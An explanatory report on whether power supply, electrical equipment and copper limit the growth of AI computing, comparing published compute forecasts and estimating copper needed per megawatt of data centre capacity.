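# Do metals and power equipment limit how fast AI computing can grow?

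## The question and the quantities behind it

AI computing is the arithmetic that specialised chips carry out to train and run artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. Engineers call the amount of it "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The chips sit in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, and need electricity to run. Supplying that electricity requires power plants, power lines and transformers, which are made with copper, steel and other metals. Opening a mine or enlarging a transformer factory takes years, while AI companies have been multiplying their computing capacity every year. People disagree about whether these slower industries will hold back AI computing, partly because they mean different things by a limit.

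### From the chip to the mine

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Facility power is everything the building draws, including power for the chips, other electronics and cooling equipment. A large site takes this power from the grid at high voltage, so it needs a substation, a yard of switches and transformers that lowers the voltage to a level the building can use. Manufacturers build the biggest transformers, called large power transformers, to order. Transmission lines connect the substation to power plants, whose turbines and generators come from other factories. Transformer factories buy copper for the windings and grain-oriented electrical steel, a special steel that few mills make, for the core. The supply chain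 for these metals starts at mines.

Data centre owners can skip some of these links. AI companies that could not get grid connections quickly enough have started generating power on site, usually from natural gas (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). Elon Musk's xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days by installing gas turbines. But turbines also come from factories with other customers, so on-site power moves the demand to another part of the chain without removing it.

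The chips have their own supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with each chip, was perhaps the tightest input to chip production in late 2025. Economists call an input the binding constraint when its shortage limits output and more of any other input would not help. An extra electrical transformer adds no computing while memory is the binding constraint, but finished chips will sit unused in warehouses if power becomes the constraint.

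### About 30 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor, and 30 GW is close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI counted the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, multiplied the number of each type by its rated power (roughly the most a chip can draw for long), and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data center.

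The multiplier is based mainly on the specifications of a recent Nvidia system, which Epoch AI analyzed layer by layer. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips because it also contains ordinary processors and storage. Switches and management machines outside the servers raise the total by a factor of 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4. Multiplying the three factors gives 2.44. The chips therefore use about 40% of the facility's power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for a little under 30%, and other electronics use the rest. The multiplier varies between facilities, mainly because their cooling differs.

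The 30 GW figure is almost certainly more than AI drew on any day. It assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time, and it includes chips that were still awaiting installation. Epoch also had to extrapolate part of the last quarter's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Scaling 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW or 18 GW. Both figures are slightly low, because the chips awaiting installation are the newest and use the least power per unit of computing.

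Capacity also differs from consumption. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, puts the electricity use of all American data centres, AI or not, at 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 22 GW. The laboratory roughly estimates that data centres use only about half of the grid connection they request, because they keep spare equipment and leave room for maintenance. An average draw of 22 GW therefore corresponds to about 44 GW of connections. Engineers size transformers and lines for the connection, so demand for transformers depends on the larger figure.

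### How fast computing grows

Epoch AI has published two growth rates that appear inconsistent. In January 2026 it reported that total computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). In October it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. The earlier trend includes 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100 pushed additions up about sixfold in a year, and the later one leaves that surge out. Only a small part of the difference comes from one figure describing the stock of chips and the other describing new sales. Epoch fitted the 3.3 trend to quarterly sales too, and described the result as growth in total capacity. This is reasonable when sales grow at a steady rate, because the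 stock eventually grows at the same rate.

When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock slows later. Suppose companies buy 1 unit of computing in the first year, 6 in the second, and 2.5 times as much in each year after that, so 15 and then 37.5. The stock goes from 7 units to 22 and then to 59.5. It grows 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold while purchases grow 2.5-fold, and the gap keeps closing. The real figures follow roughly this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 while additions grew 2.7-fold. The newest one-year growth figure for computing capacity in its *Data Insights*, from November 2026, is 2.6. For the next few years, 2.5-fold annual growth is the better starting point. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

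### From computing growth to power growth

Power does not grow as fast as computing, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the usual figure in its title, and at that rate efficiency doubles about every two years. (The 2026 chip guide repeats the 40% but pairs it with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year.)

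The rule for power follows from what efficiency means. Facility power equals computing capacity, divided by computing per watt of chip power, times the overhead for the rest of the building. If the overhead stays near 2.5, it drops out when one year is compared with the next:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in efficiency

If computing grows 2.5 times a year and efficiency 1.4 times, power grows 2.5 / 1.4, or about 1.8 times a year. With the older computing growth rate of 3.3, power grows 2.4 times a year. The growth rate matters much more than the exact efficiency gain, since even the pessimistic gain of 29% a year raises the first result only to 1.9.

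The 40% figure describes leading chips, but companies buy a mixture, which Epoch AI's chip-by-chip sales table covers. The chips sold in the first three quarters of 2024 total about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, with a rated power of 2.7 GW. Those sold in the same quarters of 2025 total 9.7 million H100-equivalents and 5.5 GW. Computing rose 2.8-fold and power just over twofold, so efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.4, in line with the rule. (The table has no power rating for one older Amazon chip, but leaving it out of both sums barely changes the result.) Multiplying the 5.5 GW by 2.5 to include the rest of the building gives nearly 14 GW of new facility power for those nine months of 2025 sales.

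*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar pattern over a longer period. It covers machines that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. Their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their efficiency by 1.34. Dividing performance growth by efficiency growth gives an expected power growth of 1.9 times a year, close to the 2.0 observed. Spending provides a rougher check. Epoch AI finds that the watts bought per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, so power should grow about as fast as chip budgets. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

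OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold, which fits an efficiency gain of around a third. This is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI calculated the computing from the power. The figures do show that a single company can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Single sites can too, as the record for power at one site has been doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

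The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate how fast computing could grow for a given growth in power. If the power industry could expand AI's supply by only 1.3 times a year, computing could still grow by 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8 times. With no new power, owners could still add computing by replacing old chips with better ones, but only as fast as they were willing to scrap working hardware.

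### Lead times, backlogs and waiting

Much of the evidence on power equipment comes as lead times, meaning the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. A manufacturer's backlog is the orders it has accepted and not yet delivered, and its yearly output is what it delivers in a year. If it serves customers in turn, a new order has to wait until everything ahead of it has left the factory:

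waiting time = backlog ÷ yearly output

A factory that has 300 transformers on order and ships 100 a year has a three-year queue. If customers order 150 more each year, the backlog grows by 50 a year. After two years it reaches 400 and the wait is four years, even though the factory is still shipping 100 a year. If the owner instead raises output to 150 a year, the original 300 orders clear in two years. A lengthening wait is therefore a sign that orders are exceeding output, but it doesn't measure how much the factory could make with another production line.

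The formula gives only a rough figure. It overstates the wait when a manufacturer is expanding and understates it when customers have paid for slot reservations, which are claims on future production that may not yet count as orders. Some buyers also order from two suppliers and cancel one order. The quoted lead time includes the weeks or months it takes to make and ship the item.

Even a very long lead time does not cap growth by itself. Suppose transformers take three years to arrive, and data centre builders need 10 in 2026 and 1.8 times as many each year after that, which means 18 in 2027, 32 in 2028 and 58 in 2029. If the builders forecast this demand, they can order 18 in 2024, 32 in 2025 and 58 in 2026, and every transformer will arrive on time. Deliveries then grow as fast as orders did three years earlier, unless factories cannot make that many transformers.

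Suppose instead that the builders had expected growth of 20% a year and learn the true rate at the end of 2026. They have 12 transformers coming in 2027, 14 in 2028 and 17 in 2029, and nothing they order now will arrive before 2030. Over those three years they fall 65 transformers short. From 2030 they can have as many as the factories can make, including the missing 65 if capacity allows. The surprise caused the shortage, and the lead time determined how long it lasted. The AI boom was a similar surprise. A utility choosing its transformer orders in 2021 had little reason to plan for a year in which additions of AI computing would grow sixfold.

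### Three meanings of "limit"

A shortage of copper or transformers could limit AI computing in three ways. It could set a ceiling, a number of gigawatts that AI never passes. It could cap the growth rate, because factories and mines can add only so much output each year. Or it could cause a one-time delay, after which growth resumes at its old pace. The table starts from the 30 GW of 2025 and gives an example of each, using invented values for the ceiling, the cap and the length of the delay.

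| End of year | No limit (1.8× a year) | Ceiling of 100 GW | Growth capped at 1.4× a year | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 54 GW | 54 GW | 42 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 97 GW | 97 GW | 59 GW | 54 GW |
| 2028 | 175 GW | 100 GW | 82 GW | 97 GW |
| 2029 | 315 GW | 100 GW | 115 GW | 175 GW |

In 2026 the delay looks like the worst of the three, and the ceiling has no visible effect. By 2029 the order has reversed. This year's equipment shortage alone is not enough to tell which of the three applies, so people who agree about the shortage can draw opposite conclusions from it.

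The difference between the columns grows when power is converted into computing. If power growth is capped at 1.4 times a year, computing can still nearly double annually, compared with growing 2.5-fold without the cap. With 2.5-fold annual growth, a one-year delay leaves the world with 40% of the computing it would otherwise have had at any given date, though it still reaches every level of computing a year later.

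Scarcity can also simply raise prices. Energy costs are small compared with the cost of AI hardware, as Ostrovsky points out, so an operator willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. If transformer output is fixed for a few years and the price doubles, data centre builders will probably keep buying while housing and wind farm developers postpone their projects. AI's share of the equipment can then rise even if total output doesn't, as long as there are other buyers to outbid.

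## What compute forecasts assume about power and equipment

Most published forecasts of AI computing start from an amount of computing and calculate how much electricity it would need. This method can't reveal a shortage because it doesn't estimate how much electricity will be available. The main exception starts from the supply of electricity and calculates how much computing it could run, but it dates from August 2024, when AI data centres were far smaller than they are now.

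### Epoch AI's report of August 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether the computing used in the largest training runs (the computations that produce new models) could keep growing fourfold a year. It considered four possible limits: power, chip production, training data, and delays in passing signals between chips. It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first limit reached.

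The demand side of the calculation began with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta had just trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including its share of the other electronics and the cooling, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). If growth continued, the largest run of 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. Its power would rise by much less:

- Chips would do about four times as much work per watt, if efficiency kept improving by 28% a year.
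- Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would double the work per watt again.
- Runs would last about three times as long, spreading the same work over more days.

Dividing 5,000 by 24 (4 × 2 × 3) gives roughly 200, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's. Epoch AI put that requirement at 6 GW. Only the chips and the 8-bit numbers save electricity, because a run that lasts three times as long draws a third of the power but uses the same total energy. If companies kept their runs to Llama's 72 days, the same calculation would give about 17 GW.

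Epoch AI estimated that a single site could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, based on press reports, remarks from the head of a large utility, and the growth that power companies expected in Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster of data centres in the US. A training run spread across many US sites could use more. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Uses other than AI would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most would have about a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run, or 8 GW, with a range of 2 to 45 GW. The 8 GW estimate was more than the 6 GW required, so the trend could continue.

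The answer depends heavily on the assumption that total capacity grows by 15% a year, because AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave. If growth were 10% a year, about 11 GW would remain for AI and the largest run could have 3 GW, half of what it needed. At 20%, the largest run could have roughly 15 GW.

The 15% came from utilities and analysts. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, was planning for 10 to 15% a year. Goldman Sachs projected 15%, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, considered the same rate for a rapid expansion of AI. These are forecasts of how much power data centres will use, but Epoch AI treated them as estimates of how much the power industry could supply, and noted that this was arguably too cautious. The calculation accounted for transformers, turbines and power lines only to the extent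 that the forecasters had.

Epoch AI noted that a transmission line takes about ten years, connecting a new power plant to the grid about five, and getting a transformer up to two. It did not include these delays in its model, but because of them it did not assume that supply could grow faster than utilities expected, even though AI companies could afford to pay for faster growth. It estimated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture to power every H100 would have added only about 20% to the cost of the hardware, or 40% by 2030.

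AI computing has since grown faster than this forecast. The projection implied about 6.5 GW of AI capacity in the US at the end of 2025 (3 GW two years earlier, growing 47% a year). Chips installed worldwide by then needed 18 to 24 GW, so if half of them were in the US, capacity there was at least 9 GW. The 2024 calculation also gave the largest company about 10 GW in 2030, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. That is an internal forecast, and the capacity may arrive later. Transformers have also become harder to get. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, puts the recent wait for high-voltage units at five years or more.

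### Power as the last line of the calculation

A year later Epoch AI and EPRI published a joint forecast of the power that one training run would need. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses the growth rule from the previous section with one more term:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The forecasters assumed that efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year and that runs would lengthen by 10 to 20%. With 33% and 20%, for example, power grows 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.2), or 2.6 times a year. They drew many random combinations from these ranges, and most of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. From a start of around 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030. (Five full years at those rates would give 5 to 20 GW, so the published range is a little lower than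 the round numbers imply.)

Most of this range is above the 2024 report's 6 GW, partly because EPRI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and a company that trains for much more than a year risks losing to a rival that starts later with better chips.

The range does not account for the supply of power or of equipment such as transformers. It is wide because nobody knows how fast chips will improve or how long companies will let a training run last. EPRI lists this omission among the limitations, and Epoch AI warned in its summary that growth on this scale might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the past trend to about 10 GW and similarly warns that runs beyond a few gigawatts may prove logistically impossible by 2030.

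Companies could work around local power limits by splitting a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run at data centres near 23 existing gas plants with spare capacity. This would reduce the need for new turbines and long power lines, but every site would still need a substation.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, starts instead from the factories that make the chips. It projects that a given area of chip would become 1.35 times as powerful each year, and that factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The supply of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, would keep output from growing faster. Together, the two rates would increase total computing power about 2.25-fold a year, to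 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Dean turned to power last, calculating that the chips would need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027, with about 10 GW for the leading company. Dean noted that the American part would be around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. This comparison is a weak test of whether the chips can be powered, because existing customers already use most of that capacity at peak demand, and a new data centre needs its own transformers whatever the national total.

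Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later counted. But Epoch AI put their facility power at 30 GW, twice Dean's figure. Most of the gap comes from the equipment around the chips, because Dean allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 and its share of the data centre, whereas Epoch AI had allowed 1,700. The error in power did not affect the forecast of computing, because power cannot slow the production or use of chips in Dean's model.

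Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that draws on Dean's, has the same structure. It projects that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031, while annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. The forecast attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. As a check, it estimates that half the output of all such machines would be enough for 390 to 430 GW. It includes no similar check for the 340 GW of new power supply. Grid connections affect only where data centres are built, because the forecast assumes that chips one region does not take will go to another.

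### The case for "months — but not years"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about a race to build human-level AI, treats power as a matter of national rivalry. It charts American electricity supply staying flat for four decades while China's rises far above it. Many people in the industry have inferred that China will win because it can build power plants and the US cannot. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) instead attributes the flat supply to flat demand. Real electricity prices barely changed over twenty years, which would be unlikely if Americans had wanted much more power than they could get. The flat supply is therefore poor evidence of how much the US could build quickly if demand rose.

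Epoch AI then asked whether the US could find 100 GW for AI by 2030, somewhat more than the 30 to 80 GW it thought likely. It looked mainly at three sources:

- **Gas.** The production plans of two of the three largest turbine makers add up to more than 200 GW by 2030, for all customers worldwide. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at times of peak demand.
- **Solar.** The US installed 40 GW of panels in 2024. Five more years at that pace would add 200 GW, which Epoch AI cut to 40 GW because solar capacity does not translate directly into data centre capacity.
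- **Flexible demand.** Power plants stand partly idle except when demand peaks. One study found room for about 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their use slightly at those times.

Solar and flexible demand alone come to 116 GW. But the 40 GW of solar is the output of every solar farm the US would build, and other customers will want some of that power and some of the turbines. Epoch AI acknowledged that it did not know AI's share of turbine orders and that its flexible-demand estimate might be too optimistic. The totals suggest that 100 GW is possible, but how much power AI companies get depends on how far they outbid other customers.

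AI companies have good reason to bid high for power. In leading data centres, the chips cost about ten times as much as the power, according to Epoch AI. Tripling the price of power would therefore raise the combined cost by about 18%. Some AI companies are already buying small turbines derived from jet engines, which can cost over 50% more than standard ones but arrive sooner.

Epoch AI concluded from this that power shortages would probably add "months — but not years" to construction times, a judgement that was not based on a model of delays. The cost argument is strong evidence that AI companies will get a large share of scarce equipment, but weaker evidence that factories will make more of it, which depends on how manufacturers respond to higher prices.

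Epoch AI accepted that getting the transformers and lines for a grid connection can take years, but argued that companies would avoid the wait by generating their own power or by agreeing to cut their use at peak times. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, found in 2026 that on-site power was often the most attractive option for new gigawatt-scale sites, and that many leading developers were planning sites of 5 GW or more in Texas that would use it.

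### The case that power is the tightest constraint

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an OpenAI-funded report from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Data centres in Northern Virginia were waiting up to seven years for power, and the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

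CSIS and Epoch AI both cite xAI's gas-powered data centre in Memphis. CSIS takes the high price xAI paid for rented generators as a sign of how scarce power is, while Epoch AI takes the speed of construction as a sign that companies can work around the scarcity. The episode supports both readings, because xAI found another source of power but paid more for it.

The two also appear to disagree about whether the American grid has spare capacity. Nominal US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW. CSIS adjusted this total to count only what grid planners can rely on at peak demand: 95% of capacity for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. At that rate, 200 GW of solar panels would count as 26 GW. Much of the growth had come from wind and solar while coal plants closed, so the adjusted total had stagnated and may have fallen. CSIS concluded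 that the country has effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a matching gigawatt of dependable supply.

Yet the 76 GW of spare capacity that Epoch AI found is compatible with this, because CSIS measured what is left at the hour of highest demand, while the 76 GW is available in nearly all other hours. Using that capacity depends on whether data centres will cut back when the grid is full. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee, but technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a scheme that could have become compulsory.

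CSIS does not claim that the limit is permanent either. It notes that American electricity use grew by about 800 terawatt-hours between 1982 and 1991, and says the engineering is not difficult. It attributes the problem to slow permits and planning, and to turbine orders that would not produce a working plant until 2030 or later. In the previous section's terms, this is a delay that could become a cap on growth if policy doesn't change.

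Jason Tofsky, a senior banker at Goldman Sachs, put it more strongly in a report: "Power is probably the forever bottleneck." *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026) described the report in October. New power projects took a median of about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. Goldman also counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed since January. Local opposition directly caused 76 of those cancellations and delays, so the count is much better evidence of a political obstacle than of an equipment shortage.

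Goldman was raising its forecasts at the same time. *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"*, a Chinese news article by Zhao (赵) on the bank's research, reports that Goldman had raised its forecast of American data centre demand in 2030 from 83 to 108 GW. The bank named turbines, transformers, transmission and skilled tradespeople as the bottlenecks, and its concern had shifted from whether there would be enough power to whether anyone could build the capacity in time. The increase implies that Goldman did not expect a hard cap near 83 GW.

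The new figure still implies a marked slowdown. If American AI capacity was 9 GW at the end of 2025 and kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach 170 GW by the end of 2030, well over Goldman's total for all data centres. The bank also has a commercial interest in the subject. Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) present power, grid construction and high-voltage components as chokepoints in *Investing in the Architecture of AI’s Future*, an article for investors.

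Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, is more concerned with the 2030s. The EPRI paper projected that American AI would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 500 GW in 2035, which would take more electricity to run than all American customers buy today. Horton sees three possible outcomes. AI companies could start paying for the necessary infrastructure now, Americans could decide that training more capable models is not a priority, or growth could slow without anyone choosing it.

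Horton's most important objection is that a gigawatt-scale site needs transformers built to order even if it generates its own power. The company avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the site has its own high-voltage network, which needs those transformers. Horton thinks solar panels and batteries might be enough for a 100 MW site, but not for one ten times larger. Epoch AI's calculations for gas, solar and flexible demand leave out transformers, so they don't resolve this objection.

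The 500 GW figure is much less certain. It assumes that someone will want that much AI and pay for it, and it starts from a rough estimate of 5 GW that later chip counts suggest was too low. With a higher starting point, demand would run into supply limits sooner. A five-year wait for equipment in 2026 still does little to stop growth in 2035 if buyers order by 2030. Horton worries that they won't, and that manufacturers, which closed factories after an earlier boom, will be slow to expand without firm orders. Epoch AI's essay covers only the years to 2030, so Horton and the essay could both be right.

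### What each forecast includes

None of these calculations include copper, electrical steel or other metals. The table shows how each treats the rest of the supply chain.

| Forecast | What drives it | Power supply | Transformers | Turbines | Power lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Extrapolates training compute; models chip production | Taken from utility and analyst projections | An obstacle, not modelled | Left out; gas plants take under two years | An obstacle, not modelled |
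| Dean, April 2025 | Models chip packaging and memory | Left out; power is a result | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| EPRI, August 2025 | Extrapolates training compute, efficiency and run length | Left out; power is a result | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Assumes 100 GW of American demand | Adds up gas, solar and flexible demand | Companies avoid the wait | Makers' production plans | Companies avoid the wait |
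| Europe 2031, 2026 | Extrapolates with a slowdown; checks against lithography machines | Left out; affects location only | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 (from Mills and Zhao) | Forecasts demand from all data centres | Mostly gas and renewables by 2030 | A bottleneck | A bottleneck | A bottleneck |
| Horton, October 2026 | Extrapolates EPRI's growth to 2035 | Compared with total American use | The main obstacle, five years or more | Waits of over five years | The grid cannot keep up |

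## How much metal AI needs and how long mines take

Unlike compute forecasters, metals analysts estimate how much metal AI will need, by multiplying a forecast of data centre construction by the copper used per megawatt. They focus mostly on copper because only silver conducts electricity better and nearly every component from generator to chip contains copper.

### Copper per megawatt

The most detailed figures come from *Copper in the Age of AI*, a January 2026 study by Yergin, Pascual and colleagues at the data company S&P Global. They added up the copper in each piece of equipment, including backup equipment. By their count, data centres other than cryptocurrency mines contain 30 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. A large new site for training AI contains 44 tonnes per megawatt, and one in China contains 47.

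*Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand* (2025), an article by the mining company BHP, gives a lower figure of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. The figure comes from a study of one real data centre, a Microsoft site in Chicago that used 2,177 tonnes in total. Microsoft built it years before the AI boom.

The investment bank Macquarie estimated that a modern data centre uses only 4.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt (S&P Global, 2024), when J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence were using roughly 20 to 40. Macquarie based its figure partly on optical fibre replacing copper data cables, but Yergin and colleagues estimate that fibre saves 4 to 5 tonnes, which explains little of the difference. Most of the copper carries power, which fibre can't do. *Copper in Data Centers* (Copper Development Association, 2023) attributes 75% of the copper in common components to power distribution.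 Macquarie probably counted fewer parts of the building.

Some of these organisations benefit from high estimates. BHP sells copper and the Copper Development Association promotes it. Yergin and colleagues mention that one mining company is "not a member of this study", which suggests that others are. But the two financial firms arrived at similar estimates, so 27 to 50 tonnes is a reasonable range, which leaves a little room above the highest estimate.

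Two other figures are wrong because of their units. Nvidia wrote in a 2025 article that the busbars (solid bars that carry current to the servers) in a one-gigawatt data centre could need 500,000 tons of copper. At that rate, the busbars for thirty gigawatts would take 15 million tons, over half of what the world uses in a year. In the same article, Nvidia gave 200 kilograms of busbar for a one-megawatt rack of servers. That makes 200 tonnes per gigawatt, or about 440,000 pounds, so someone probably confused pounds with tons. The Copper Development Association put the capacity of third-party data centres in the US at over 5 terawatts, but it must have meant gigawatts, because 5 terawatts is almost four times what all American power plants can generate.

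Copper use per megawatt may fall as racks get more powerful. The metals consultancy CRU expects racks to reach a megawatt or more and points out that higher-voltage systems could then use less copper. Power is voltage times current, so a one-megawatt rack draws 20,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts, and the smaller current can flow through a thinner conductor.

### What the power supply adds

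Yergin and colleagues also give the copper content of power plants, cables and transformers. The table shows these figures converted to tonnes per megawatt of data centre.

| Item | Copper per megawatt of data centre |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 27 to 47 tonnes |
| Gas power plant of the same capacity | 3.3 tonnes |
| Solar farm, counting 13% of its capacity as dependable, as CSIS does | 17 tonnes |
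| 100 km of underground transmission cable to a 1 GW site | 2 tonnes |
| One set of small transformers (2.5 megawatts each) | 0.4 tonnes |

The data center building contains more copper than all the equipment that supplies its power. A site that generates its own power from gas needs only about a tenth more copper than the building alone. A gigawatt of small transformers contains about 400 tonnes of copper, a trivial amount for the copper market, so the long waits for transformers must come from something else, such as factory capacity or electrical steel.

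The consultancy Wood Mackenzie appears to disagree. Its announcement, carried by Press Portal as *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium* (2026), puts the aluminium and copper used in grid upgrades at three to four times the amount in "server-only" estimates. That comparison combines the two metals, and overhead power lines mostly use aluminium. Grid upgrades also serve other customers, so the amount of metal attributed to AI depends on how an analyst divides it.

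### AI's share of the world's copper

Yergin and colleagues expect the world to add up to 30 GW of data centres of all kinds each year until 2030. At 27 to 50 tonnes of copper per megawatt, adding 30 GW (30,000 megawatts) a year would take 0.8 to 1.5 million tonnes of copper annually, or 3 to 5% of the roughly 28 million tonnes the world uses. The trading house Trafigura's estimate of one million tonnes by 2030 falls within the 0.8 to 1.5 million tonne range.

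Yergin and colleagues themselves forecast that demand from data centres will rise from 1.1 million tonnes in 2025 to 2.5 million in 2040, or 6% of the total demand they expect by then. They also estimate that the power plants and lines supplying data centres will need 1.0 million tonnes a year by 2040, but they don't make clear whether the 2.5 million includes this. If it doesn't, the two together make up about 8% of total demand.

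These shares are small partly because 30 GW a year is a slow forecast by the standards of the AI industry. If the power capacity of AI keeps growing 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, the additions pass 30 GW in 2027 and keep rising:

| Year | AI capacity added | Copper at 27 to 50 tonnes per megawatt | Share of 2025 world demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 GW | 0.6 to 1.2 million tonnes | 2 to 4% |
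| 2027 | 43 GW | 1.2 to 2.2 million tonnes | 4 to 8% |
| 2028 | 78 GW | 2.1 to 3.9 million tonnes | 8 to 14% |
| 2029 | 140 GW | 3.8 to 7.0 million tonnes | 14 to 25% |

If the exponential trend lasted to the end of the decade, AI's annual copper needs would rise by 1.7 to 3.1 million tonnes from 2028 to 2029. Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026) reports that the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body that publishes copper statistics, expected total world use to grow by 2% in 2027, or less than 0.6 million tonnes. So copper is a minor concern for AI at today's rate of construction but would become a major one if the trend continued.

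Even then, AI companies could outbid most other buyers, as they can for power. Yergin and colleagues priced the copper for a $3 billion, 230-megawatt training site at about $115 million, so doubling the copper price would add less than 4% to the site's cost.

### How analysts calculate a copper gap

Yergin and colleagues forecast that the world will be 10 million tonnes of copper short in 2040. They estimated demand by multiplying the number of each product they expected people to buy (cars, air conditioners, wind turbines, data centres) by the copper in it. This gave 42 million tonnes, 14 million more than in 2025. Data centres account for only 1.4 million tonnes of the increase, compared with 7.1 million for electric cars, renewable power and grids, and about 5 million for traditional uses such as construction and machinery.

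On the supply side, they expect mines to produce 22 million tonnes in 2040, after a peak of 27 million in 2030. Recycling would provide another 10 million, up from 4 million, if the share of copper that recyclers recover from discarded products rises from 50 to 66%. The gap is what remains:

42 − 22 − 10 = 10 million tonnes

Yergin and colleagues discount the planned output of new mines because companies abandon many projects. They count 90 to 100% of the output of committed projects, 65% of probable ones and 40% of possible ones. But they are inconsistent about whether their total of 22 million tonnes includes these projects. The notes to their charts include them in mine supply, while the main text gives 22 million as the output without any new mines or expansions. If the main text is right, new projects would close part of the gap.

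In an open market, a gap like this never appears in the record. Nobody can use copper that nobody has produced, and stockpiles can cover a shortfall only for a while. Suppose buyers want 42 million tonnes at today's price and producers offer 32 million. Buyers bid the price up. Some of them switch to aluminium or cancel projects, while scrap dealers collect more and mining companies reopen old pits. The market might settle at 36 million tonnes, with 6 million tonnes of demand gone and 4 million tonnes of extra supply. (These last three numbers are invented. How strongly metal output responds to price is the subject of the next section.)

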